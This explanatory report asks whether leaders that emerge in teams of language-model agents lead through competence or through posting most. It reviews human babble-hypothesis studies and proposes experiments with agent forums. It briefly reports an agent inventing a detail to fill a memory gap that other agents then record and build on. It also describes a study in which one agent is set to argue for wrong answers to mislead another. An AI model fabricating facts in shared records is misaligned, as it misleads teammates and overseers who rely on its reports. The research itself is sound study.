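# Do emergent leaders among language-model agents lead through competence or through talking most?

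## Agents, shared forums and leaders nobody appointed

Emergent leadership is leadership that arises within a group without an appointment or a vote. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least the 1950s, and it has begun to appear among software agents. These agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on a task by itself, sometimes for hours. Developers often set several agents to the same task and let them exchange messages. Occasionally one agent starts assigning work to the others, who then do it.

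Suppose five agents are searching for the source of groundwater contamination. During the first hour, each runs its own tests and posts the results on a shared message board. Then one agent posts a plan in which it will vary the position of the source, a teammate should vary the start date, and another should stop testing a value that has already failed. The others follow its instructions for hours, though nobody appointed it leader. It may lead because it is the best of the five at the task, or only because it posts more than the rest, posted first, or wrote as if it were sure.

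### What an agent knows about its teammates

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop. When the model writes a request to run a tool, such as a command that opens a file, the program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues writing. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes this round as one turn. An agent can go through many turns without a human typing anything between them, unlike a chatbot that waits for its user. Agents also use tools to post messages to teammates and read their messages.

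A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. A model starts every call from scratch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so when it writes, it can use only its training and the text in the context window. When a long job fills the window, the software clears or summarises it, and the agent can then use only what was saved from the earlier text.

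Language-model agents have only text to judge each other by, while people on a project team learn who is good at what from faces, tone of voice and years of gossip. One agent's standing with a second agent consists of words in the second agent's context window, such as the posts the second agent has opened, the scores that came with them and any notes it made. An agent that posts all day can easily take up more of that space than a better agent that works without posting. This alone is a reason to take seriously the idea that agents become leaders by talking most.

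### Teams with a forum and no manager

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran a large number of teams in which nobody was in charge. They wanted to know whether a fixed budget of computation goes further on many lone agents, one big team or several small teams. Although they were not studying leadership, their teams are close to the ideal case for studying who leads, and they serve as the recurring example here.

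Each team consists of copies of one model, in most runs Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Each copy has its own context window and sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with its own files. Teams usually have ten members but range from two to 100. The twelve tasks include writing faster code for graphics chips, producing formal mathematical proofs and solving the groundwater problem. Agents work for twelve hours, or six on one cybersecurity task. On most tasks, an agent can submit work repeatedly to an automatic judge, which scores it, but must wait between submissions. The team's result is the best verified submission by any member.

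The members share a forum, a message board that all of them can read and write to. An agent can post a message with a title of up to 120 characters and a body of up to 64,000, which is enough for a whole solution file. It can also list the titles, with unopened posts marked, and read one post in full. The software attaches the author's current best score to every post. An agent learns about the forum from a single note in its first prompt. In the note, Wang and colleagues tell the agent how many peers it has, ask for clear wins and clear failures with the exact change and measured score, and suggest checking the titles before each new experiment. They leave both posting and reading up to the agent. Posts are not delivered automatically, so an agent that never runs the list command never finds out what its teammates wrote. Wang and colleagues describe the members as "independently attacking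 this exact task" and mention no roles, manager or division of work.

Because all the members are copies of one model, they start the run with the same ability. One copy may find a good idea early by chance, and its history then differs from the others', but it cannot become the leader by being a better model. The records are also unusually complete. The forum stores every member's reads and posts, and the judge logs the submissions. Wang and colleagues analysed 166,831 posts from 707 runs of the Qwen teams, and 5,196 posts from 40 runs with another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They did not vary who spoke first or how much anyone posted, so their logs can show that an agent led but are weaker evidence of why it did.

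Small differences between set-ups can change what is left for a leader to do. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) also uses identical agents with separate contexts, no roles and a common log, but each agent first claims a numbered slot and then declares an approach that differs from those already claimed. These rules cover some of what a leader might otherwise do, which is to keep teammates from pursuing the same approach.

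The AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, differs more. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day on goals lasting one to three weeks. They run on different models, so some may well be more capable than others. Each has its own virtual computer and memory file, and they talk in a group chat. At the start of every session, the software puts the recent chat into each agent's prompt. A talkative agent's messages therefore enter its colleagues' context windows whether or not they would choose to read them, whereas in the forum of Wang and colleagues a teammate has to open a post first. Kozobarich likens the Village to a field site, and it offers cases to study rather than controlled comparisons.

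### Leading means that others follow

An emergent leader is an agent nobody appointed whose instructions or plans the others repeatedly follow. An agent that writes forty instructions is not a leader if everyone ignores them, nor is an agent that makes one good suggestion that a teammate takes up. *How collective reward structure impedes group decision making*, an experimental study of human groups, supports this definition by treating leadership as the result of followers' choices.

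*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which applies the sociology of disasters to recent incidents with autonomous agents, uses "hierarchy" to mean temporary delegation and accepted coordination. The term explicitly excludes stable rank, enforceable command, and control over resources. Leadership in the forum teams is similarly limited. A member that gives instructions cannot lock a teammate out or take away its submissions, and nothing happens to a teammate that ignores the instructions.

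Researchers can check, with varying certainty, whether anyone followed a leader. A teammate may post that it accepts an assignment, but writing such a post takes little effort. The forum's records show whether the teammate opened the post containing the assignment, and the judge's log shows whether it then submitted the assigned work. There is good evidence that a teammate carried out an instruction only when the log matches what it posted.

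Several other figures look like emergent leaders, and confusing them with one would spoil the question.

An appointed manager is the simplest kind of leader to set aside. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran teams in which they told one agent that it was the orchestrator, and told the nine workers that they could not choose their own experiments and had no channel of communication except the orchestrator. In June 2026 AI Digest (2026) added an agent named Fine-Tuned Leader to the Village and gave a group of other agents the goal "Follow your leader!". It is clear why the others follow that agent, since humans picked it and told them so. A leader can still emerge in a group that already has an appointed one. In *Should you become a leader in online collaborative learning*, a study of student discussion forums, researchers assigned leaders at random, and in some groups another student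 also took up the role, for instance by posting extra questions for the rest to discuss.

An elected leader gets the group's consent all at once, while an emergent leader gains its position gradually, without running for it, as other agents follow its instructions. AI Digest once asked the Village agents to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal. It reports that the vote ended in a three-way tie, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff and chose an interactive fiction game. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates elections in which candidates write plans for managing a common resource, the other agents vote, and the winning plan guides the group until the next election. It compares these groups with groups that have a fixed leader or none. Agents can also choose a leader without anyone leading. In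 *AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark for coordination among agents, each agent answers whether it is the leader, and the group passes if exactly one says yes, even if no agent has given an instruction.

A popular poster is an agent whose posts the others open often. They may open them because the results are useful, and then go on with their own plans. The best scorer is the agent with the highest score from the judge. Its teammates may copy its whole solution and submit it themselves, which is influence, but they still decide for themselves what to try next. One agent can be the most-read member, the best scorer and the leader at once, but the definition of "leader" should not require this. If "leader" meant the agent with the best score, leaders would be competent by definition, and the logs could not be used to test whether agents lead through competence.

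### Five possible reasons

The obvious candidate for explaining leadership is task competence, meaning how well an agent does the task alone. To measure it on the groundwater problem, one would have each agent work without the forum and compare the scores. If competence explains leadership, the agent that scores highest alone should be the one that others follow later.

The alternative to competence is talkativeness, or how much an agent posts, counted in messages or words regardless of quality. The idea comes from research on human groups. Under the babble hypothesis, speaking time predicts who emerges as leader, largely regardless of the quality of what is said.

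Speaking first is different from speaking a lot. The first agent to post a plan gives the others something to join, and joining an existing plan takes less work than drawing up a rival one. An agent could post a single plan in the first ten minutes, write little afterwards and still determine what the group does.

An agent may also gain influence by sounding confident. It could report the same two results as "this direction is closed" or as "this direction did badly in my two tests". A teammate without time to repeat the tests may take the firmer wording for stronger evidence.

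Organising skill is a fifth candidate, which appears in the logs of real teams but is left out of the contrast between ability and talk. It is how much an agent improves the group's result by dividing, ordering and settling its work. This can matter in the groundwater task, where an answer consists of nine numbers that give the position, size, concentration, start time and duration of the source. Each agent may submit one answer every two minutes, so a team of five has at most 150 tries an hour. Whenever two agents submit the same nine numbers, one try is wasted. An agent that keeps the team from duplicating answers can therefore help a good deal, even if it is no better than the others at guessing where the source lies. The same skill would be worth much less on a task where agents never interfere with each other's work.

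These explanations overlap in practice. An agent has to post messages to hand out work, so a good organiser will probably look talkative in any message count, even if posting a lot doesn't itself win followers.

### What a team stands to lose

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, judge teams of equal members by a strict standard called strong synergy. A team meets it if it does at least as well as its best member does alone; beating the average member is not enough. They measure the shortfall as the relative synergy gap:

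relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

Suppose four agents, each working alone, would answer 80, 60, 50 and 50 questions out of 100 correctly. If the team always adopts the first agent's answers, it scores 80 and the gap is zero. If it instead adopts the answers of whichever agent posts most, and posting is unrelated to ability, it can expect the average member's score of 60. That is 20 points below what the first agent would score alone, so the gap is 20/80, or 25 percent.

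How a bad leader harms a team depends on how the team's result is counted. In the experiments of Pappu and colleagues, four agents discuss a question for four rounds, and their majority answer afterwards becomes the team's answer, so a persuasive agent that is wrong can directly make that answer wrong. In the forum teams, the best submission counts, so a bad leader cannot undo a teammate's good score, but it can send everyone to search in the wrong place for hours. In a setting like the Village, errors can also spread through shared records. Kozobarich describes how an agent may fill a gap in its memory with an invented detail, which other agents then record and build on.

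How a developer should respond also depends on why an agent leads. If agents follow competence, the developer may only need to put a strong model in the team. If they follow whoever speaks first, it would help to collect every agent's view before any of them reads the others, as Pappu and colleagues do before their discussions. If they follow confident wording, requiring a measured score with every claim should reduce the effect. If they follow whoever posts most, the natural remedy is to cap the number of posts. But if the busiest poster leads because it organises the work well, a cap would mainly restrict the agent the team needs most.

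## What studies of human groups found about talking and leading

The babble hypothesis grew out of attempts to count what people do in a discussion. In *Interaction Process Analysis* (1950), the Harvard sociologist Robert Freed Bales described how an observer could sort every remark into one of twelve categories, such as giving an opinion or asking for a suggestion. Researchers could then compare each member's share of the remarks with the group's view of who had led. Bales claimed that people who emerge as leaders talk a lot, and decades of later work supported this claim. *ML-SPEAK* (2024), a paper on predicting who speaks when in a conversation, lists frequent speaking as one of the most consistent predictors of leader emergence.

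Researchers use the name "babble hypothesis" for two claims. The first, that group members who talk more are more likely to become leaders, has wide support. The second is that leadership depends on how much members talk, regardless of the quality of what they say. A correlation between talking and leading can't establish the second claim. Capable people may talk more because they have more to contribute, and a group may let someone talk more because it already treats that person as its leader.

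### The 2020 study and its successor

MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, studied groups that could talk freely, as in ordinary life, and also measured the members' abilities and personalities. Dolan (2021) describes the procedure in *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders*. The researchers recorded 256 college students in 33 groups of four to ten. Each group played a military simulation called BCT Commander or a business simulation called CleanStart, with ten minutes to plan and sixty to play. The researchers randomly picked one member of each group as the operator, who worked the game's controls. After the planning and again after the game, every participant named one to five people who had emerged as leaders. The researchers measured talkativeness as time spent speaking and leadership as votes from the other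 members.

Students who spoke longer received more votes, even after MacLaren and colleagues accounted for intelligence, personality, gender, earlier knowledge of the game and the operator's role. MacLaren (2021), in *Speaking Time and Leadership*, writes that leadership is far more strongly linked to speaking time than to scores on common personnel tests, including tests of cognitive ability. Gender was the second-strongest predictor, well behind speaking time. Men received about one extra vote on average, and their longer speaking time did not explain it.

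Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues repeated the test with a different task in *Signaling with babble?* (2025). According to *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an article from Louisiana State University, 198 students in 38 teams met over Zoom and tried to climb a simulated Mount Everest. Each member held information that nobody else had, such as a weather forecast or a climber's state of health, which gave everyone a similar reason to speak. The researchers assigned the roles at random. Members who spoke for a larger share of the time again ranked higher as leaders, and teammates could tell fairly well how much each person had spoken. Unlike the 2020 study, this one found no significant difference between men and women after accounting for speaking time. It left open whether a steady speaker makes a different impression from one who talks in bursts.

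Both studies are good evidence that the amount of talk matters beyond the speaker's traits. They are weaker evidence that the quality of the talk doesn't matter, because an intelligence test measures the speaker and not the remarks. A clever student may talk nonsense while a student with an average score makes useful remarks because they happen to know the game. MacLaren told Dolan that researchers may not yet have found the best way to quantify what people say.

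Votes alone also don't show that anyone followed, since a group can name someone as its leader without having done anything that person proposed. MacLaren notes that the few studies of groups in which researchers know members' standing by other means, such as formal position, have given less consistent results than the laboratory work, and he doesn't know why. He also warns against concluding that a group should let one person talk all the time, since groups with very uneven speaking time tend to perform worse.

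### Making people talk more

The surest way to test whether talking produces leaders is to change how much someone talks. Alex Bavelas and three colleagues did this in *Experiments on the Alteration of Group Structure* (1965). Their groups discussed a problem, and then the members ranked one another. The experimenters chose a member who had spoken little and ranked low. In the next discussion, they used small coloured lights to reward that person for speaking and to discourage the others from speaking. The quiet member talked more and rose in the rankings. In a third discussion without the lights, that person kept some, but not all, of the new standing.

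Since the experimenters chose who would talk, the person's ability can't explain the rise. But the lights also made the three other members talk less, and listeners may have taken their silence as agreement. The experiment shows that outsiders can make someone a leader by changing how much each member talks, though it doesn't fully isolate the effect of one person's talking.

Henry Riecken studied influence itself, not just ratings, in *The Effect of Talkativeness on Ability to Influence Group Solutions of Problems* (1958). He gave one member of each group a hint that pointed to a good solution, choosing either the member who had talked most in earlier discussions or the one who had talked least. Groups adopted the solution more often when the talkative member had the hint. Both members had the same information, so the difference came from who was speaking or how hard that person pressed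 the point. Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to testing whom a group follows.

Two studies from the 1970s varied the quantity and quality of contributions separately. Regula and Julian (1973), in *The Impact of Quality and Frequency of Task Contributions on Perceived Ability*, found that group members were seen as more influential when they contributed more often, but not when their contributions were better. Sorrentino and Boutillier (1975) had a trained accomplice in each group speak a lot or a little and make good or poor remarks. The accomplice's ratings as a leader depended on how much he spoke. Participants thought he was more competent when his remarks were good, but this did little to make him look like a leader.

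These results are the best support for the claim that quality doesn't matter, but they come from artificial settings. MacLaren and colleagues object that some of the earlier experiments restricted how participants could communicate, withheld reliable information from them, or both. People who can't check a claim can judge it only by how it is said and how often. Laboratory groups have often had no way to test their members' claims, which puts them in a different position from groups that can.

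### Seeming competent

People who follow talkers may believe they are following ability. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff examined this in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), using "dominant" to mean tending to be assertive and forceful. In one of their studies, groups of four students solved mathematics problems from a business-school admission test. Members thought their dominant colleagues were better at mathematics, although those colleagues' actual ability didn't justify it. Dominant students simply offered more answers, and offered them sooner. On 94 percent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody proposed.

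The dominant students led without bullying anyone. Their teammates accepted them because they kept volunteering, which made them look capable. If asked why they went along, the teammates would have said that the leader was good at mathematics. Followers' reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether a leader leads through competence, and researchers need a separate measure of ability.

Confidence can have a similar effect. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, studied people who rate their own ability higher than it is. In one study, they gave business students a list of historical names, events and books, some of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Students who claimed to know many of the invented items were overestimating their knowledge, and by the end of the term they had gained higher status in their project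 groups. In other studies in the paper, overconfident people spoke more often and in a more assured tone, and their peers took this for competence.

So overconfident people will probably rank as talkative in any count of speaking time, and some of the influence that researchers credit to talking may come from confidence. The students in these studies also seem to have believed what they claimed, which may be why they gave their teammates so little reason to doubt them.

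### When a group knows who its expert is

Human groups can judge their members by more than how much they talk. In *The Effects of Member Expertise on Group Decision-Making and Performance*, Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) had groups of three play Mastermind, in which players work out a hidden code from feedback on each guess. Groups that learned beforehand which member was best at the game gave that member's suggestions a great deal of weight. Groups that didn't know this also favored their best member's suggestions, but less strongly.

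Mastermind favours competence more than the discussions in the talk experiments did, because every guess brings feedback. Bad ideas are soon exposed, and even an uninformed group has some chance to work out who is reasoning well. A group discussing a problem in human relations gets no comparable feedback. The talk experiments and the Mastermind result are consistent if people use evidence of ability when they have it and rely on talk and confidence when they don't. I know of no single study that settles this, but it fits the pattern better than the claim that quality never matters. By contrast, the language-model teams of Pappu and colleagues often failed to use their expert.

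### Why talking might bring votes

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the effect of talking on who becomes a leader. Mullen, Salas and Driskell sorted them in a 1989 review whose title names salience, motivation and artefact. Anderson and Kilduff's results suggest another possible explanation, that people take talking as a sign of ability.

Sorrentino and Boutillier favoured motivation as the explanation for why people who talk more are seen as leaders. Speaking up takes effort and risks embarrassment, so a member who often does it appears to care about the group's task. The others may prefer a committed leader to a brilliant one who doesn't seem interested. If this is right, people should stop being impressed once they learn that the person talked for some reason other than commitment.

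*Perception of leadership status in a free operant group discussion situation*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Hawaii, tested this with lights like those of Bavelas. It used 18 groups of seven, in which four people discussed problems while three others listened from separate rooms. The experimenter gave one chosen member a green light for every contribution and a red light after 30 seconds of silence. The other three discussants got red lights for talking and green ones for keeping quiet or agreeing with the chosen member. He presented the lights as a panel of experts' verdicts on whether each person was helping the discussion. One discussant and one listener knew about the scheme from the start, and that listener believed he was working the lights himself through a dummy control box. Another discussant learned the truth after the session but before ranking the members.

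The chosen member rose in everyone's rankings, including those of people who knew that the lights had caused the talking. This counts against motivation as the main explanation, since the informed participants had good reason to discount what they heard. It isn't conclusive, because the lights also rewarded the other discussants for agreeing. Even informed listeners heard the others constantly agree with the chosen member, and they might reasonably have ranked that member higher for it, whatever had prompted the agreement.

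If the ability reading is right, listeners use talk as a rough cue to competence. LSU's article reports that speaking time correlates with measures of intelligence but may reflect dominance better, and *ML-SPEAK* likewise cites evidence that dominant people speak for longer. MacLaren and colleagues found that speaking time still predicted votes when they held intelligence constant. So if their students were using talk to judge ability, they were giving it more weight than the speakers' test scores warranted.

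The salience explanation is simpler. People look at whoever is speaking, and later they remember that person when a questionnaire asks who led. *Emergent Leadership Detection Across Datasets* (2019) gives some indirect support. It describes a program trained to pick out the emergent leader from recordings of group meetings, for which the most useful single set of features was where people were looking. The best version, which combined gaze with posture, was right between 40 and 60 percent of the time in the first minutes of a meeting, and clearly more than 60 percent of the time after a quarter of an hour. Gaze could as easily be a sign of leadership as a cause of it, so the result doesn't show that attention creates leaders. Riecken's experiment is evidence that salience doesn't affect only the questionnaires, because his talkative members also changed the solutions their groups adopted.

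People who talk most may also become leaders because their talk comes with useful work. MacLaren gives the example of someone who opens a meeting, sums up the discussion so far, suggests a direction, answers questions and hands out tasks at the end. That person may well speak more than anyone else, though for less than half of the meeting. The others would be following the person's organising, and the speaking time would be a by-product. MacLaren leaves it to future research whether the people who coordinate a group's efforts also talk most. He adds that unhelpful talk can also make a good impression if there is enough of it, so organising can't fully explain why talkative people become leaders.

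Experimenters can't change how much a person talks while keeping everything else about that person the same, but a simulation can do something similar. Cao, MacLaren and colleagues (2020), in *An Agent-Based Model of Leader Emergence and Leadership Perception within a Collective*, built artificial groups whose members have separate settings for talkativeness and intelligence. These "agents" are simple programs that follow fixed rules, unlike the language-model agents in this report. Because the designers can change one setting and leave the other alone, the model is useful for working out what a theory implies. But it can't show how much weight real listeners give to talk, because the designers have to write that rule themselves.

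### Without a voice, fatigue or a career

Nearly all of these studies put people in a room or on a video call, where they could hear and see one another. Evidence from programmers suggests that the talk effect does not depend on voice, posture or gaze. *Follow the Leader* (2022) examines open-source software projects, where volunteers work together mostly in writing and some come to lead. Of all the factors measured, the amount a developer wrote was most strongly associated with becoming a leader.

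The paper reports a 95 percent increase in the leadership hazard (the rate at which developers who aren't yet leaders become leaders) for each one percent more text. That can hardly be meant literally, since ten percent more text would then multiply the rate by about 800. The figure probably applies to a larger step on a logarithmic scale. The ranking of the effects is more useful than the number. A developer's existing reputation also helped, and so did an inspiring way of writing, beyond the quantity and quality of the technical work. Expressing doubt was not always a handicap. Still, these are correlations, and people who become leaders may already have been writing more because others were turning to them.

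Fatigue matters because talking can be a sign of commitment only if the speaker gives something up to do it. A volunteer who answers questions at midnight is giving up sleep. A language-model agent uses computing time to write a post, and perhaps some of its context window, but it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. Fifty posts from an agent are therefore weak evidence of how much it cares, if it cares about anything. Its teammates might still defer to it. They learned to write from human text, in which frequent contributors are often the committed ones, and they may have learned to treat frequent posts as a sign of commitment. This is a conjecture, and the human studies can't test it.

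Talking can also help people's careers. A student who talks in front of classmates, or a programmer who answers questions in a well-known project, may gain a reputation that lasts for years. This gives ambitious people a reason to talk, which is partly why talkativeness and dominance go together. An agent in a twelve-hour run has no career to advance, so if one copy of a model posts far more than its identical teammates, ambition is an unlikely reason. A chance early success or an instruction in its prompt seems more plausible, and neither has much to do with personality.

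The largest difference may be that people in a meeting compete for speaking time. Usually only one person can speak at a time, so each minute one member takes is a minute the others lose, and everyone present has to hear it. On a forum like that of Wang and colleagues, all the agents can post at once without silencing each other, and an agent could post ten times as much as anyone else and still go unread. The nearest equivalent to speaking time may therefore be how much of an agent's writing its teammates open, rather than how many posts it writes.

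## How competence and talkativeness can be told apart

Researchers can vary one trait at a time more easily in language-model agents than in people. They can replace the model that runs an agent, limit its posts or change the name its teammates see. They can therefore state the competence and talkativeness explanations as predictions about the effects of such changes.

The claim that leadership tracks competence predicts that if a researcher makes an agent better at the task, and keeps the amount it posts the same, the agent will lead more often. The matching claim about talk predicts that an agent will lead more often if it posts more while its ability stays the same. Each claim concerns a difference between two probabilities:

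competence effect = P(leads if capable) − P(leads if weak), with talk held fixed

talk effect = P(leads if talkative) − P(leads if quiet), with competence held fixed

Competence and talkativeness can both have positive effects on who leads, so evidence for one doesn't refute the other. The strict form of the babble hypothesis, in which quality hardly matters, requires a positive effect of talkativeness and an effect of competence close to zero. Logs of ordinary runs don't directly measure either effect, because nobody held competence or talkativeness fixed, and they can be misleading in several ways.

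### Giving instructions is a form of talking

An agent on a forum can't direct its teammates without posting. Suppose five agents each post 40 results, and one of them also posts 30 instructions that the others follow. A researcher who counts every post will find that the leader, with 70 posts, talks most, even if the others followed it only because it had the best results.

Leaving instructions out of the count solves only part of the problem, because leading also produces other posts. A leader answers questions about its plan, confirms results and corrects teammates who have misread an assignment. Counting how much of an agent's writing its teammates open does not help either, since they have to open the leader's posts to learn what to do next.

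A better solution is to count posts in an early period, before anyone has given instructions, and check whether the count predicts who leads later. In one twelve-hour run that Wang and colleagues read in full, the eventual leader began coordinating the others after about an hour and a half, which leaves a usable early period. If an agent hands out work in its first message, there is no such period, and only an experiment can help. Early posts can also result from something else, such as an early success, so this method removes the circularity but does not prove that talking produced the leader.

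To count instructions, Wang and colleagues searched the posts for words that express a behaviour, but some of these words are ambiguous. An agent might use "claim", for instance, to reserve an experiment or to complain that a teammate's claim was wrong. The researchers read samples of the matches and narrowed their searches, but they still describe the counts as approximate. Some agent in any team will also give the most instructions, so researchers need to compare its share with a chance baseline, which is the share the top agent would reach if all agents were equally likely to give each instruction.

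### Capable agents may have more to report

A capable agent will have more successes to post, and if it works quickly it will have more results of every kind. Its teammates may then follow it because they see so many of its posts, in which case competence produces leadership by making the agent talk more.

Suppose that a stronger model raises an agent's chance of leading by 12 percentage points when the agent can post freely, and by 4 points when the researcher holds its number of posts constant. The 12-point effect is relevant to a developer who wants to know whether the strongest model will end up in charge, and the 4-point effect to someone who wants to know whether followers respond to ability apart from the volume of posts. An analysis that adjusts for the number of posts tries to estimate the 4-point effect, and a careless reader could conclude from it that competence hardly matters.

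Competence and talkativeness are especially hard to separate on Wang and colleagues' forum, because every post shows its author's best score, so agents that post often also show their scores often. A teammate that follows such an agent because of its score is responding to evidence of competence, but researchers who only counted posts would attribute the choice to talkativeness. Researchers could hide the scores in a random half of the teams. If frequent posters led less often in those teams than in the others, then frequent posters in the other teams gained followers partly because their posts showed their scores.

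### Identical copies can only be lucky

Competence, as the claim uses the word, is a lasting trait that an agent would carry into its next run. Copies of one model don't differ in it, yet their scores in a single run can differ widely. On the groundwater task, the solo agents of Wang and colleagues scored 49.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 18.9. The best of ten such agents would score 79.9 on average, about 30 points above the mean. That agent would look highly competent, but if it started again from scratch, its expected score would be 49.1, the same as the others'.

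Leadership among copies of a model can therefore depend only on current success, luck or position. Position includes any accident of the set-up, such as being listed first or starting a few seconds before the rest. If the leaders among copies had high scores, it would mean that agents follow success when they see it, but it would not show that a stronger model tends to take charge of weaker ones.

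To test the competence claim, researchers need team members that differ in competence. Mixing models is an easy way to get them, but different models also write differently and post different amounts. Riecken's old experiment with people suggests a cleaner method, using identical copies of one model and giving one copy a hint about the solution. That copy is then better at the task, while its model and habits stay the same. The hint may also make it write more confidently, so researchers would have to check its wording.

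### An invented example

Made-up numbers can illustrate what a clean result would look like. Suppose a researcher forms 400 teams of four agents, with one agent of each type per team: capable and talkative, weak and talkative, capable and quiet, weak and quiet. Every team ends up with exactly one leader.

| Teams led by an agent of each type (invented) | Talkative | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
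| Capable | 200 | 56 | 256 |
| Weak | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Talkative agents lead 320 of the 400 teams (80 percent), and capable agents lead 256 (64 percent). Half the members of every team are talkative and half are capable, so each figure would be about 50 percent if the trait made no difference. Both traits matter in this example, but talkativeness matters more than competence.

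Comparing cells shows the effect of each trait with the other held fixed. Talking raises the chance of leading from 14 to 50 percent among capable agents and from 6 to 30 percent among weak ones, an average of 30 points. Competence raises it from 30 to 50 percent among talkative agents and from 6 to 14 percent among quiet ones, an average of 14 points. Competence adds more points for talkative agents (20, against 8 for quiet ones), but it multiplies a quiet agent's chance by more (2.3, against 1.7 for a talkative one). Researchers who claim that competence counts only for agents that speak up should therefore say whether they are comparing percentage points or ratios.

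Telling competence from talkativeness also takes many teams. With 400 teams, the margin of error on the 64 percent is about five points. With 40, it would be about 15 points, and the competence effect could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues have only 10 or 11 teams of ten for each task, which is enough for their question about scores but far too few for this one.

Now suppose that every capable model was also talkative and every weak one quiet, so the researcher had only two types of agent. If followers chose between these types in the same proportion as before, 200 to 24, the capable, talkative agents would lead 89 percent of the teams. The researcher could not tell whether they led because of their competence, their talkativeness, or some mixture of the two, and observing more teams would not help.

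Comparing weak, talkative agents with capable, quiet ones shows which trait counts for more. In the full example, the weak, talkative agents led 120 teams and the capable, quiet ones led 56. Ordinary teams may contain few agents of either type, so researchers will usually have to create them.

### Changing how much an agent posts

The simplest intervention is a posting quota. Researchers could pick one agent in each team at random and limit it to five posts an hour while the others post freely. They would also have to limit words, or the agent could make up for the quota by writing longer posts. Because the choice is random, the restricted agents should be as able as their teammates on average. If talking produces leaders, the restricted agents should still lead less often than their teammates.

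A quota that lasts the whole run brings back the circularity, since an agent with few posts can't give many instructions. Researchers could instead apply the quota for two hours, lift it, as Bavelas did with his lights, and count only what happens afterwards. Any remaining difference would come from the early talk.

Quotas can also change what an agent writes. An agent told it has only five posts may save them for its best results, which would raise their average quality. An agent that must post more may pad its messages. The software could avoid this by withholding a random share of an agent's posts without telling it, so that the posts its teammates see are of the usual quality, but teammates would then sometimes wait for answers that never reached them.

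Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, varied message length directly. A deciding agent read the opinions of five peers and then answered a question with a known answer. The experimenters told one peer to argue for a wrong answer, in anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. On a benchmark about social bias, the longer arguments lowered the deciding agent's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points when it ran on the small model Qwen2.5 7B. With the larger Qwen2.5 14B, they lowered accuracy by about 10 points on questions whose text made the answer clear and had little effect on ambiguous ones.

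The same study varied competence in a separate experiment. Three peers argued for the wrong answer, and a Qwen2.5 7B decider lost more accuracy when those peers ran on the 14B model than when they ran on the 7B one. Because Ko and colleagues never varied length and capability together, their results can't show which matters more. A three-paragraph argument may also contain more reasons than a sentence, so the length experiment doesn't isolate talkativeness. Each decision also took a single round, which is enough to measure influence but not leadership.

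### Changing the model behind a name

Researchers could vary competence in a team that already has a leader by switching the leader to a weaker model partway through, for example at the third hour. The agent would keep its name, its old posts and its teammates' notes about it. If its teammates stop following it as its results get worse, they were responding to competence. If they keep following it, they may be relying on its reputation or responding to how much it posts. The weaker model may post less than the original, so this test needs a posting quota too.

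Swapping a leader's model may not change competence as cleanly as researchers intend, because the new model works from the old one's history. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes experiments in which one model takes over another's work partway through. When Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, its behaviour moved towards the small model's. For example, its rate of verification fell close to the small model's level. The paper notes that such shifts don't by themselves prove that the inherited habits caused the changes in performance. Still, researchers should measure the new model's performance with the old history in its context window, rather than rely on its score from a fresh start.

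A new leader could also gain or lose followers because of its writing style. In several of Ko and colleagues' tasks, wrong arguments from Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen deciders more than wrong arguments from GPT-4o did, which may mean that agents find text from their own model family more persuasive. It would help to try each swap in both directions and with followers from more than one family.

### Shuffling the names

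Agents can associate a name with a reputation that its owner no longer deserves. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models first judged which of their peers was reliable and then answered a question. When a model picked the wrong peer, its accuracy dropped sharply, so its opinion of a peer affected how it used that peer's answer. If something similar happens in teams, an agent could keep its followers for hours after its advice stopped being good.

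Researchers could test this by swapping the names of the leader and a quiet teammate halfway through a run, while leaving both agents' abilities and posting habits unchanged. If the others keep following the leader's original name, the leader's standing comes from its reputation. If they follow the leader's posts under the teammate's name, they are responding to what the posts contain. The swap can't show whether the leader earned its reputation through good results or through many posts. To find that out, researchers would also need to set a quota on posts early in the run.

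Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran a related shuffle in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families elected a leader, who needed three quarters of the votes. The agents saw each other's true model families in some runs, shuffled families in others, and no families in the rest. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that took up each other's votes, and scored how well these clusters matched the families. A score near zero means no relation, and a score of one means a perfect match.

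Del Giudice and colleagues required every agent to send its message to exactly two peers each round, so no agent could win votes by sending more messages. They did not test whether the more capable models won, but they did find that labels affected how the agents grouped. In balanced groups of nine with shuffled labels, the clusters scored 0.35 against the families the agents saw and 0.10 against the real ones. Without labels the score was 0.08. Meaningless colour names also split the groups, so the effect of labels doesn't depend on what a brand is known for.

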